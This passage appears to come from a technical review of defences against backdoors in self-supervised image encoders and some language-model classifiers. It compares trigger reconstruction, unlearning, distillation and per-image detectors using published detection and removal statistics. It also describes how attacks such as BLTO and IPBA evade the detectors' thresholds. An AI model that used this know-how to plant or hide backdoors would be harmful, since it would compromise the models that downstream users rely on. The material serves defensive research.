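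The rule saves little effort when there are many clusters. With 100, a random choice would waste only one stamp in 100. Which triggers the defender draws from should matter more. If the defender draws evenly from the triggers for all the other clusters, a ship gets the truck trigger in one of every nine stamped views with ten clusters, and in one of every 99 with 100. The other stamps use triggers for clean clusters. These triggers tend to be large and may contain real features of the class, like the airplane in *Pick your Poison*. An encoder that learns to ignore such a pattern may get worse at recognising airplanes. Drawing only from the triggers that the outlier test flagged would avoid this problem, but if the test flagged the wrong cluster, the training would miss the backdoor.

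### What the 50% rate balances

Let $p$ be the probability of stamping the second view, and write $x_2^{(j)}$ for the view with the trigger on it. The average loss for an image is then

$$-(1-p)\cos\big(f(x_1), f'(x_2)\big) \;-\; p\,\cos\big(f(x_1), f'(x_2^{(j)})\big)$$

The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on clean images and the second removes the trigger's effect. Zheng and colleagues explain the 50% rate in their conference slides as giving equal weight to clean accuracy and attack removal. At $p = 0$ the method becomes ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which hardly weakened the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' poisoned classifiers. At $p = 1$ the copy never trains on a clean view, so it keeps its behaviour on clean images only to the extent that what it learns from stamped images carries over to clean ones.

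The paper calls 50% optimal, but its main text has no experiment that compares rates. Weighting the two terms equally also does not give them equal influence. In the example above, the correction for the stamped view was more than twelve times as long as the one for the clean view. Removal therefore dominates early in training, and the terms' influence evens out only as the copy unlearns the trigger. A lower rate might remove the backdoor almost as well.

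The effective rate also depends on whether the defender stamps the trigger before or after augmentation, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In its text, the defender adds the trigger to the second view after augmentation, but in its printed algorithm, the defender stamps the image first and then augments it. The order matters for patches because cropping can remove them. If a 32-by-32 image has a 5-by-5 patch in one corner, 264 of the 289 possible 16-by-16 crops contain no part of the patch, so about 91% of randomly cropped views would show no trigger. Milder crops lose fewer patches, and a whole-image trigger survives any crop. An advantage of stamping first is that the copy also sees resized and recoloured versions of the trigger, much as the encoder did if the attacker poisoned its training data.

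### What holds the representation in place

The points below are consequences of the loss, deduced from its formula. Zheng and colleagues did not set out to test them, and they are not findings of the paper.

No term in the formula pushes different images apart. SimCLR and MoCo v2 do this with negatives, so the procedure is closer to BYOL. SSL-Cleanse lacks the predictor and slowly moving target that prevent collapse in BYOL, but it starts from a trained encoder and its target is fixed. If the copy did collapse to a single vector, its loss could not fall below about $-\sqrt{0.24} \approx -0.49$, given the average similarity of 0.24 that Feng and colleagues measured among clean images. A copy that imitates the reference can come much closer to −1.

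Only the frozen reference keeps the copy's representations close to the original ones. If the reference slowly followed the copy, as BYOL's second network does, any damage to the copy would become part of the next target. The frozen reference constrains the copy only on the defender's images and their augmented views, so if those images show animals and vehicles, the loss does not directly protect the representations of traffic signs. The loss also ignores the length of the representation vectors. A classifier trained after the repair can adapt to changed lengths, but one trained before it may need retraining.

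The fixed target also explains how the repair can protect tasks that the defender knows nothing about. If the copy's output on a stamped image has similarity $1-\delta$ to the clean target, and both vectors have length 1, they lie $\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart. Consider a linear classifier that scores classes $a$ and $b$ with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$. The difference between the two scores then changes by at most

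$$\|w_a - w_b\|\,\sqrt{2\delta}$$

For $\delta = 0.02$, the distance is 0.2. A mismatch this size can change the label only if the image was already fairly close to the boundary between two classes, whatever the classes are.

The guarantee covers only the trigger used in training. Suppose that the attacker's patch sets off two features in the encoder, one for its left half and one for its right half, which move the representation by $a\,d_1$ and $b\,d_2$:

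$$f'(x \text{ with patch}) = f'(x) + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$$

If the reconstructed trigger contains only the left half, training drives $a$ towards zero. The second feature never fires on the reconstructed trigger, so reducing $b$ would not lower the loss. The full patch may then still move images to the target class. Something similar could happen with the large square trigger in Wang and colleagues' face-recognition model, which the reconstruction matched poorly. Neural networks often reuse features, so unlearning one pattern may weaken the response to others, but this isn't guaranteed. A defender can check for a remaining backdoor by running the search again on the repaired encoder.

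### Two other designs for encoders

Clean behaviour can also be preserved without a fixed target. In *SSLDefender*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recover a trigger with a search related to DECREE's, then train a "student" that starts as the backdoored encoder. The student receives each image with and without the trigger, and one part of the loss pulls the two outputs together. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out that this part alone would also shift the clean representations. In the two-number example, a clean ship at $(1, 0)$ and a stamped ship at $(0, 1)$ could meet halfway, at about $(0.71, 0.71)$, which would put even the clean ship halfway between ship and truck.

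Their remedy is a "teacher", a fine-tuned version of the encoder that receives only clean images. The second part of the loss keeps the student's clean outputs close to the teacher's. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,W(\text{student clean},\, \text{student stamped}) + \beta\,W(\text{student clean},\, \text{teacher clean})$$

where $W$ is a sliced Wasserstein distance. It projects the representations in two batches onto many single directions and compares the resulting distributions of numbers. This distance does not check that each stamped image returns to its own place. If the trigger turned all the ships in a batch into dogs and all the dogs into ships, with the same set of vectors overall, the first term would be zero. SSL-Cleanse compares every image with its own clean view, so its loss would penalise the swap. Zhang and colleagues describe SSL-Cleanse as a method that filters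 poisoned images out of a dataset and retrains on the rest, which is a different kind of defence from the procedure above.

Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-ABD*, treat removal as a min-max problem. They first simulate a trigger adversarially, then remove the backdoor by distillation, training the encoder to reproduce suitable feature vectors. A problem of this kind has the general form

$$\min_{f'} \max_{\delta}\; d\big(f'(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

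where $\delta$ is a limited change to the image and $d$ measures the distance between representations. The inner search looks for the most disruptive change and the outer one trains the encoder to resist it. Such a search needs no clusters, and if the defender repeats it during training, it can pick up parts of the backdoor that an earlier round missed. But clean encoders also have small input changes that disrupt their output. Some of the training may therefore go into general robustness, which can cost clean accuracy without doing much about the attacker's trigger.

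### Hardening classifiers against many triggers

MOTH, the method in *Model Orthogonalization* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), trains supervised classifiers against reconstructed triggers without first deciding which class is the target. It defines the distance between two classes as how hard it is to make the classifier label all or most images of one class as the other. In many published models these distances are very small and counterintuitive. For instance, turtles can be closer to birds than cats are to dogs. A small distance makes an attack easier, so MOTH tries to increase all of these distances.

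According to *DECK* (2022), which proposes a competing method, MOTH uses Neural Cleanse to generate two triggers for each pair of classes, one for each direction. It stamps them on images of the corresponding classes and trains the classifier to resist them. Ten classes form 45 pairs and 100 classes form 4,950, so instead of going through them all, MOTH picks the pair whose distance is likely to grow most in each round. It measures the distance between two classes by the L1 norm of the trigger, which is similar to counting changed pixels and so suits patches better than faint changes to the whole image.

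SSL-Cleanse would be similar to MOTH if the defender drew from the triggers for all clusters, because the copy would then learn to resist movement towards every cluster. The main difference is that MOTH uses a label as the correct answer, while SSL-Cleanse uses the reference's output.

MARTINI, introduced in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026), extends hardening to semantic triggers, which vary with the image and blend into its meaningful features. A single mask and pattern can't describe such a trigger, so MARTINI reconstructs whole backdoor samples, images that reproduce the attack's effect, and trains the model on them. An encoder defence could in principle do the same, since the loss in SSL-Cleanse needs only a clean view and an altered one, no matter how the altered one was made.

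### Where a triggered input should go

Some removal methods push triggered inputs away from the attacker's class without specifying where they should go instead. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) examine this problem in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. A common method, gradient ascent, raises the classifier's loss on triggered examples that carry the attacker's label. Each step lowers the target class's score and raises every other class's score in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a classifier gives a triggered news article a probability of 0.90 for Business, the target, 0.08 for Sports and 0.01 each for World and Science. The step raises the score for Sports eight times as much as the score for World, even if the article is about an election. The classifier may then start labeling triggered articles as Sports, an effect called trigger shifting.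 The attack success rate would not reveal this because it counts only predictions of the original target class.

Their own method trains the classifier to respond the same way with and without the trigger. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and its triggered version $x^t$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h(x), h(x^t))\big] + \lambda_3\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

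The first term is the ordinary classification error on clean data. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities for the two versions differ. The third aligns the hidden features $h$, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$. The method has no negative pairs, despite the word "contrastive" in its name.

Chapagain and colleagues tested it on text classifiers built from BERT, DistilBERT, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2, which sorted film reviews, social media posts and news articles. They used labels throughout and tested no image encoders, so their results support the general idea of invariance more than the loss in SSL-Cleanse. That loss guards against trigger shifting for the trigger it trains on, because it trains the encoder to map each stamped image to that image's own clean representation.

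In an experiment relevant to the role of the frozen reference, they removed one term of the loss at a time and measured how often triggered inputs from other classes still got the attacker's label. Removing the penalty on weight changes did the most harm. For Qwen2 on news articles with an inserted trigger word, the rate rose from 9.33% to 40.93%. This is surprising because the penalty keeps the weights near those of the backdoored model, which might be expected to preserve the backdoor. Their explanation is that the penalty stabilises training. SSL-Cleanse has no such penalty and anchors the outputs instead of the weights, so the result does not carry over directly, but it suggests that the choice of anchor can affect backdoor removal as well as clean accuracy.

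The method also depends on a good estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues use clustering to find suspicious training examples, then infer the trigger from them. They did not run the training with the true trigger for comparison, so when an attack survives, their results don't show whether the estimate was poor or the unlearning itself failed.

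## Detection experiments: how often reconstruction finds the backdoor

SSL-Cleanse repairs an encoder only if its outlier test flags at least one cluster, so any backdoor the search misses stays in place. To measure how often this happens, researchers train many encoders, plant backdoors in some, and count how many encoders the detector classifies correctly.

### SSL-Cleanse on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues trained 600 backdoored and 600 clean encoders, all with ResNet-18, a small standard architecture. They trained 50 of each for every combination of two poisoning-only attacks (SSL-Backdoor with its patch, CTRL with its whole-image trigger), two datasets and three training recipes. SSL-Cleanse classified 81.33% of the 1,200 encoders correctly.

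| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 99 of 150 | 14 of 150 | 78.3% |
| SSL-Backdoor | ImageNet-100 | 108 of 150 | 22 of 150 | 78.7% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 112 of 150 | 14 of 150 | 82.7% |
| CTRL | ImageNet-100 | 131 of 150 | 24 of 150 | 85.7% |
| Both | Both | 450 of 600 | 74 of 600 | 81.3% |

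*Totals over the three training recipes, derived from Zheng and colleagues' results.*

SSL-Cleanse missed one backdoored encoder in four and flagged about one clean encoder in eight. Its accuracy varied by less than two percentage points across recipes but more across attacks, from 78.5% for SSL-Backdoor to 84.17% for CTRL. It caught 69% of the encoders backdoored with SSL-Backdoor and 81% of those backdoored with CTRL, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between the attacks.

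CTRL's trigger was easier to find even though it is harder to see. This may be partly because CTRL had the higher attack success rate (ASR) in every combination of dataset and recipe, and a stronger backdoor should be easier to reconstruct. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because CTRL was much weaker on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, and SSL-Cleanse still caught more of the ImageNet-100 encoders. The choice of target class seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and detection accuracy stayed above 75%.

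SSL-Cleanse's outlier test wrongly flagged 9% of clean encoders on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet-100. If trigger sizes were normally distributed, it would flag 21% with CIFAR-10's ten clusters and 90% with ImageNet-100's 100. Unusually small triggers are evidently rarer in clean encoders than they would be under a normal distribution, though they still become more common as the number of clusters grows.

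SSL-Cleanse can correctly classify an encoder as backdoored but flag the wrong cluster. Suppose a backdoored encoder has the same 12.3% chance as a clean one of having some unrelated cluster with a small trigger. Then the share $p$ of backdoored encoders in which the test finds the real target satisfies $p + 0.123(1-p) = 0.75$, so $p$ is about 71%. In around 20 of the 450 successes, the test would have flagged only an unrelated cluster, and the repair would train those encoders to ignore the wrong trigger.

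### What a flag is worth when backdoors are rare

Half of the encoders in the experiment had a backdoor. The share among published encoders is unknown but presumably far smaller. If 100 of 10,000 encoders had a backdoor, SSL-Cleanse would detect 75 of them at the measured rates, but it would also flag about 1,221 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 6% of the flagged encoders (75 of 1,296) would have a backdoor.

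In general, if a share $q$ of encoders has a backdoor, and the detector catches a share $d$ of those and flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, then

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,a}$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $d = 0.75$, half the flags would be correct only if $a$ fell to 0.76%, about a sixteenth of the measured rate. A threshold stricter than 2 would lower $d$ as well as $a$, and Zheng and colleagues report their detection rates only for a threshold of 2. An encoder that passes the test has a 0.3% chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1% before the test.

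The harm from false alarms depends on what the defender does with flagged encoders. Discarding them all would throw away about 16 clean encoders for each backdoored one. A defender who repairs them instead loses less, since the repair took about 7 minutes on ImageNet-100, after a search of about 20 minutes. But Zheng and colleagues report repair results only for backdoored encoders, so the effect of the repair on a wrongly flagged clean encoder remains unknown.

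### The effect of clusters and images

Detection depended heavily on the number of clusters. On ImageNet-100, SSL-Cleanse reached 80% accuracy with 100 clusters, which Zheng and colleagues report as a 30% gain over plain Kneedle's 20 clusters. Accuracy with 20 clusters was therefore 50%, no better than chance, if they mean percentage points, or about 62% if they mean a relative gain. Either way, a wrong cluster count makes detection much less accurate, which is a concern for defenders whose images, unlike ImageNet-100's, don't fall into a known number of equally large classes.

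The amount of data mattered more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet-100. Zheng and colleagues varied it for CTRL on BYOL encoders, again with 50 backdoored and 50 clean encoders per test:

| Dataset | Encoders flagged | With 5% of the training set | With 8% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 28 of 50 | 37 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 7 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| ImageNet-100 | Backdoored | 38 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 43 of 50 |
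| ImageNet-100 | Clean | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Detection accuracy rose from 71% to 80% on CIFAR-10 and from 82% to 85% on ImageNet-100 as the share of images increased from the smallest tested to the largest. With more images, SSL-Cleanse caught more backdoors, but false alarms did not decrease. ImageNet-100 is a larger dataset, so 5% of it is about 6,300 images, which is more than there are in 10% of CIFAR-10. The experiments did not test a defender with only a few hundred images.

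Differences of one or two encoders in a table like this mean little. The main experiment tested the same combination of CTRL, BYOL and CIFAR-10 and had 36 catches and 4 false alarms, while the 10% column here has 38 and 8. With 50 encoders and a catch rate near 75%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, or three encoders.

### DECREE on strong backdoors

DECREE, which looks for one small trigger that makes all representations alike, has a much better overall result. Feng and colleagues tested it on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. It caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones, an accuracy of 98.9%. When they grouped the backdoored encoders by three sources of target and compared each group with the same 111 clean encoders, accuracy ranged from 97.7% to 99.1%.

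Among encoders trained only on images, DECREE detected all 261 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of 87 clean ones. The three backdoors it missed were all in image-text encoders.

Feng and colleagues planted the image-only backdoors with BadEncoder's method and kept only encoders whose ASR in the targeted downstream task was at least 99%. (They measured strength differently for attacks with a text target.) This selection favors DECREE, because a backdoor that works on nearly every image is likely to have the dense region that DECREE searches for. The experiment therefore shows that DECREE almost always finds strong backdoors of this type, but not whether it finds weaker ones.

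Scanning a downstream classifier can also work well on such backdoors when the defender knows the right task. In Feng and colleagues' timing test, Neural Cleanse used the full downstream dataset, including the target class, and missed only one backdoored encoder. ABS, a scanner that looks for individual neurons that can force a classifier's output, missed none.

### The attacks DECREE missed

DECREE missed SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, whose reconstructed triggers had relative sizes of about 0.23, well above the 0.1 threshold. It detected a third poisoning-only attack, CorruptEncoder, which pastes the target object and a patch trigger onto various backgrounds. The reconstructed trigger for CorruptEncoder had a relative size of about 0.08.

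Feng and colleagues attribute the SSL-Backdoor result to the attack's weakness. Its ASR was below 10%, which a clean ten-class classifier can reach when ASR is measured over all test images, so this encoder had hardly any working backdoor to detect. The CorruptEncoder result supports their explanation. CorruptEncoder also relies on poisoning and a patch, but it is a strong attack and DECREE detected it, so poisoning alone does not hide a backdoor from DECREE.

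For CTRL they blame the whole-image trigger, although the way CTRL mixes triggered images with the target class could also be the cause.

Other researchers' measurements confirm that the same attack can vary greatly in strength. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports an attack success rate of 13 to 21% for SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10, depending on the recipe, compared with about 10% for clean encoders. It reports 32% for CTRL on SimCLR, whereas Li and colleagues measured 85% with the same share of poisoned images. The finding that DECREE misses SSL-Backdoor therefore covers only one implementation of the attack. Zheng and colleagues' SSL-Backdoor encoders had success rates of 32 to 48%, so running DECREE on those would be more informative.

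### Why 81% and 99% are not comparable

The two headline figures come from tests with no attack in common.

| | SSL-Cleanse | DECREE |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | 600 backdoored, 600 clean | 333 backdoored, 111 clean |
| Attacks | SSL-Backdoor and CTRL | Mostly BadEncoder's method |
| ASR of the backdoored encoders | 32 to 82%, average per setting | At least 99% for image targets |
| Backdoored encoders caught | 75% | 99% |
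| Clean encoders flagged | 12% | 2% |
| Accuracy from flagging everything | 50% | 75% |
| Correct flags if 1 encoder in 100 has a backdoor | 6% | 36% |

Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE is about 50% accurate on poisoning-only attacks, the same score a detector would get on a balanced set by labeling every encoder clean. They did not test SSL-Cleanse on BadEncoder. DECREE's 36% in the last row is also uncertain, because it is based on only two false alarms. That count is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%, which would put the share of correct flags anywhere from roughly 80% down to 14%.

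False-alarm rates are easier to compare than catch rates because they are measured on clean encoders, which don't depend on the attack being studied. DECREE looks better on this measure. It compares only one number per encoder with a fixed threshold, while SSL-Cleanse can produce a false alarm on any cluster.

Evidence from outside the two teams is less favourable to both. The 2024 paper on bi-level trigger optimisation introduces BLTO, a poisoning-only attack that trains a small network to generate a faint trigger for each image. The attacker simulates how a victim would train an encoder on the poisoned data and adjusts the trigger so that it still works after that training. BLTO reached an ASR of about 90% on CIFAR-10, but its anomaly index was 1.56 with SSL-Cleanse and 1.34 with Neural Cleanse, both below the threshold of 2. A single index is not a detection rate, but it shows that SSL-Cleanse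 can miss a strong backdoor as well as a weak one. Since BLTO's trigger can differ between images, no single mask and pattern describes it exactly.

DECREE also misses some backdoors. *IPBA* (2025) describes a barely visible trigger for federated learning, in which many devices train one encoder without pooling their images. The triggers DECREE reconstructed for this attack all had relative sizes above its detection threshold of 0.1. An attacker who trains a backdoor to evade DECREE can also push the size over the threshold, though the attack then succeeds less often.

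### Detectors that check images instead of encoders

Several newer detectors check whether the encoder's output fits each incoming image, instead of reconstructing the trigger. This lets them handle triggers that a mask and pattern can't describe, but they leave the encoder unchanged and produce no trigger to unlearn. The defender has to run them on every image for as long as the encoder is in use.

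*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to rebuild an image from its representation and a few visible patches of the original. It scores each image $x$ by the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image. If the encoder represents a cat image containing the trigger as an airplane, the rebuilt image should not look like a cat, so the score should be high. DeDe hides 90% of the image during most training runs and 99% during testing, which forces the decoder to rely on the representation.

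In a test with equal numbers of clean and triggered images, DeDe caught 93.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images and flagged 6.9% of the clean ones. For CTRL, the figures were 87.2% and 12.8%. Hou and colleagues adjusted the decoder's training specifically for CTRL, which a defender could not do without knowing the attack. Their CTRL encoder also placed triggered images far from all clean ones, whereas Li and colleagues describe triggered images as entangled with the target class. The two groups may have tested rather different backdoors, both called CTRL.

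DECREE judges encoders rather than images, so to compare it with DeDe, Hou and colleagues measured how far each image lies from the reconstructed trigger. This adapted test had an AUC of 0.362 on BadEncoder. The AUC is the probability that a random triggered image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance, and reversing the score would give 0.638. Although the adapted test did poorly, DECREE correctly judged the encoder to be backdoored. DECREE failed on DRUPE, a training-controlled attack designed to make triggered representations resemble clean ones, for which DeDe had an AUC of 0.997. Hou and colleagues did not apply DECREE to CTRL because CTRL's trigger covers the whole image.

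Rare triggered images cause the same problem as rare backdoored encoders. Hou and colleagues tested DeDe with 100 triggered images among 10,000. Against the BadEncoder attack, it detected 92 of the triggered images but also flagged about 820 clean ones. Against CTRL, it detected 90 and flagged about 1,900 clean ones.

*TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) does better on this count, but only for patches. It covers part of the image with a random square, moves the square to many positions, and compares each masked image's representation with the original's. The similarities form one group for a clean image and two for a triggered image, because covering a quarter or more of the patch breaks the backdoor and changes the representation sharply. The defender needs no other images and no access to the weights, but must query the encoder many times per image. A 15 by 15 pixel square has 324 possible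 positions in a 32 by 32 image.

On small encoders with BadEncoder backdoors, TrojanDec missed at most 1.12% of triggered images and flagged at most 1.02% of clean ones. If one image in 100 carried a trigger, about half of the images flagged would be triggered, even at the 1.02% false-alarm rate. The technical report version of *TrojanDec* (2025) adds a test on a released CorruptEncoder model, where it missed 1.33% of triggered images and flagged 3.78% of clean ones. Liu and colleagues do not compare TrojanDec with DECREE or SSL-Cleanse. They assume the trigger is a patch, but a trigger like CTRL's has no single location for TrojanDec's square to cover.

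Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *DEFUSE*, return to DeDe's idea with a stronger image generator. They adapt a pre-trained diffusion model to produce an image $G(f(x))$ from the suspect encoder's representation. A representation keeps the subject of a picture but loses most of its detail, so they don't compare pixels. They pass both images through a trusted encoder $\phi$ and compute

$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(G(f(x)))\big)$$

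A low value means that the generated picture shows something different from the input. They tested DEFUSE against DeDe and a version of DECREE that scores images. For the attacks on image-only encoders, the area under the precision-recall curve was:

| Attack | DECREE | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
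| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

*Results from Chen and colleagues; 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5 if half the images carry a trigger.*

DEFUSE performs best throughout, but the DECREE column is weak evidence of how well DECREE detects backdoored encoders, because it reports a version that scores individual images. That version caught only 0.1% of BadEncoder's triggered images, although Feng and colleagues' original version flagged every BadEncoder-type image encoder they tested. On an image-text encoder, the image-scoring version found 56.9% of CTRL's triggered images, but 39% of the images it flagged were clean.

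DeDe's results are also far below those in its own paper. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to their larger images, which are 224 pixels wide and harder to rebuild pixel by pixel. They also found that DeDe's decoder can fill in a picture from the visible patches without using the representation. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, shrinking the trigger to a size of 4 lowered DeDe's AUC to 0.824, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

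DEFUSE also performs poorly when triggers are rare. Chen and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the data and let each defence discard up to 10% of it. DEFUSE found 43.8% of the triggered images for SSL-Backdoor, and the ASR fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. When they used its findings and 10,000 clean images to train an additional classifier, the detection rate rose to 99.8% and the ASR fell to 0.1%. The same step raised the detection rate of PatchSearch, an older method for finding poisoned images, from 23.1% to 98.3%, so much of the improvement came from the clean images and the classifier.

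A related method does not generate images. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare the suspect encoder's representation of an image with trusted encoders' representations of the same image. They train a small network to distinguish matching sets of representations from sets in which the suspect encoder's output belongs to a different image. They prove that an ideal version of this network separates the two kinds of set on average, by a margin that grows with the information the encoders share. The proof is about randomly mismatched images, so it covers triggered images only to the extent that a backdoor makes the encoder respond as if it had received a different image.

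## Removal experiments: attack success against clean accuracy

In a removal experiment, researchers repair an encoder known to have a backdoor, then train a downstream classifier on it. They report the classifier's attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. Both are needed to judge the repair, since an encoder that no longer recognises anything also has a low ASR.

### SSL-Cleanse's own results

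Zheng and colleagues repaired encoders in the same twelve settings as in their detection experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 32% and 82% before the repair and below 2% in every setting afterwards, averaging 0.3% on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point. For CTRL, the paper's text gives an average loss of 1.06 points, but the figures in its table average about 1.24.

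These success rates are about as low as they can go. Suppose a clean classifier has accuracy $A$ on $C$ equally common classes and spreads its mistakes evenly. It then puts a share

$$\frac{1-A}{C-1}$$

of the images from other classes into the attacker's class by accident. At 80% accuracy on ten classes this is 2.2%, and at 70% accuracy on 100 classes it is 0.3%. As far as the ASR can tell, the repaired encoders respond to the trigger no more than a clean encoder would.

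The backdoors were not especially strong before removal, since BadEncoder's usually succeed on about 99% of images. Other researchers have had trouble getting the same attacks to work. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports that on CIFAR-10, SSL-Backdoor has an ASR of about 13% with MoCo v2 and 39% with BYOL, and that both SSL-Backdoor and CTRL stay near chance on ImageNet-100. Any repair would look successful on an encoder whose backdoor barely worked. Zheng and colleagues' encoders did have working backdoors, but the ASR before removal needs checking in every removal experiment.

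Accuracy fell more on a different downstream task, STL-10, where it went from 77.53% to 75.04%, or 2.5 points. This fits the training loss, which preserves representations only for images like the defender's own. STL-10 contains mostly the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, so accuracy could fall further on a less similar task.

### Encoders the detector missed

SSL-Cleanse's detector missed a quarter of the backdoored encoders, and the repair takes the detector's list of triggers as its input. The paper does not say whether the removal results include the missed encoders. If the defender leaves those encoders alone, the average ASR after the whole procedure is

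$$d\,A_{\text{after}} + (1-d)\,A_{\text{before}}$$

where $d$ is the share that the detector catches. With $d = 0.75$, an ASR of 50% before and 1% after, this comes to 13%. The real figure might be somewhat lower, since weak backdoors are probably easier to miss. Still, averages below 2% are hard to reconcile with a quarter of the encoders going unrepaired. Either the results cover only encoders that the detector flagged, or Zheng and colleagues repaired every encoder regardless of the verdict. A defender who relies on the detector should therefore expect a higher average ASR than the removal results suggest.

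### A rival group's test

Peng, Yang and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse alongside their own method in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. Their method, TSC, reconstructs no trigger. It relies on the fact that reordering the neurons in a layer, with a matching change in the next layer, leaves a network's output unchanged. TSC reorders a copy of the encoder so that its weights differ as much as possible from the original's. It then trains a curved path between the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

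$$\gamma(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_{AB} + t^2\,\theta_B$$

Training changes only the middle weights $\theta_{AB}$ and uses only clean images. Networks partway along the path should therefore handle clean images reasonably well but lose the backdoor, because nothing in the training preserves it. TSC takes the network at $t = 0.25$, reorders its neurons to match the original again, and trains another path to recover accuracy. It runs the whole process twice.

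An older method, mode connectivity repair (MCR), also trains a path with clean images but skips the reordering. All three methods used 5% of the clean training images, and all the encoders were trained with SimCLR.

| Encoders | Measure | No repair | MCR | SSL-Cleanse | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, 6 tests | ASR | 99.2% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| BadEncoder, 6 tests | Clean accuracy | 77.4% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
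| CTRL, 8 tests | ASR | 55.3% | 33.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| CTRL, 8 tests | Clean accuracy | 66.4% | 63.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| No backdoor, 6 tests | Clean accuracy | 79.7% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 74.7% |

*Averages calculated from Peng and colleagues' results.*

SSL-Cleanse did well in this test, which was run by an independent group. It also worked against BadEncoder, which Zheng and colleagues had not tried. For the encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR from 98.79% to 1.23% on traffic signs and from 98.71% to 7.95% on house numbers. It did so even though its clusters seemed poorly suited to the attack. The targets included a road sign and the digit one, but the defender's images came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100, so there were no clusters of road signs or digits.

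The reconstructed trigger may not explain all of the reduction in ASR. MCR, which uses no trigger, reduced the ASR on the same traffic signs to 0.54%, so extra training on clean images was evidently enough there. On the house numbers, MCR left it at 65.58%. The CTRL attack also remained much more effective after MCR than after SSL-Cleanse. In these cases, stamping the trigger seems to have made a difference, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Running SSL-Cleanse's training without any stamps would be a cleaner comparison.

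In this test, SSL-Cleanse lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points for CTRL and 5.5 for BadEncoder, more than in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Unfamiliar downstream tasks explain only part of the difference, because the CTRL encoder also lost 4.6 points on CIFAR-10, the dataset used for pre-training. The training settings may also matter, as may the amount of data, since Zheng and colleagues used up to 10% of the training set. *GhostEncoder* (2023) reports a far worse result for its own attack, with accuracy falling to 24.05% after SSL-Cleanse.

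Peng and colleagues also repaired clean encoders, for which Zheng and colleagues give no results. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points, almost the same as for BadEncoder, so most of the loss seems to come from retraining rather than from removing a backdoor. Accuracy changed in all six of these tests, so Peng and colleagues must have applied the repair whether or not the detector flagged the encoder, unless it wrongly flagged all six.

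### Distillation instead of a trigger

Other defenders use distillation alone, without searching for a trigger. They train a student model to reproduce a teacher's behaviour on clean images, hoping the student learns everything except the backdoor.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, tried this on CIFAR-10 encoders with 5% of the clean pre-training images. They began with NAD, a method for supervised classifiers. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network to serve as the teacher and uses the original as the student. It then aligns their attention maps, which record where in the image each layer responds most strongly.

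They also compared three starting points for the student: the backdoored weights, as in NAD; random weights; and random weights followed by a short round of self-supervised training on the clean images.

| Encoder | BadEncoder: accuracy | BadEncoder: ASR | SSL-Backdoor: accuracy | SSL-Backdoor: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 75.9% | 99.2% | 72.8% | 62.0% |
| Fine-tuned teacher alone | 68.0% | 21.6% | 69.8% | 13.9% |
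| Student from backdoored weights | 69.6% | 27.5% | 70.7% | 9.3% |
| Student from random weights | 70.2% | 17.5% | 69.5% | 5.9% |
| Student with short clean training | 68.8% | 15.3% | 70.2% | 8.9% |

*Averages over three downstream tasks, from Han and colleagues' results.*

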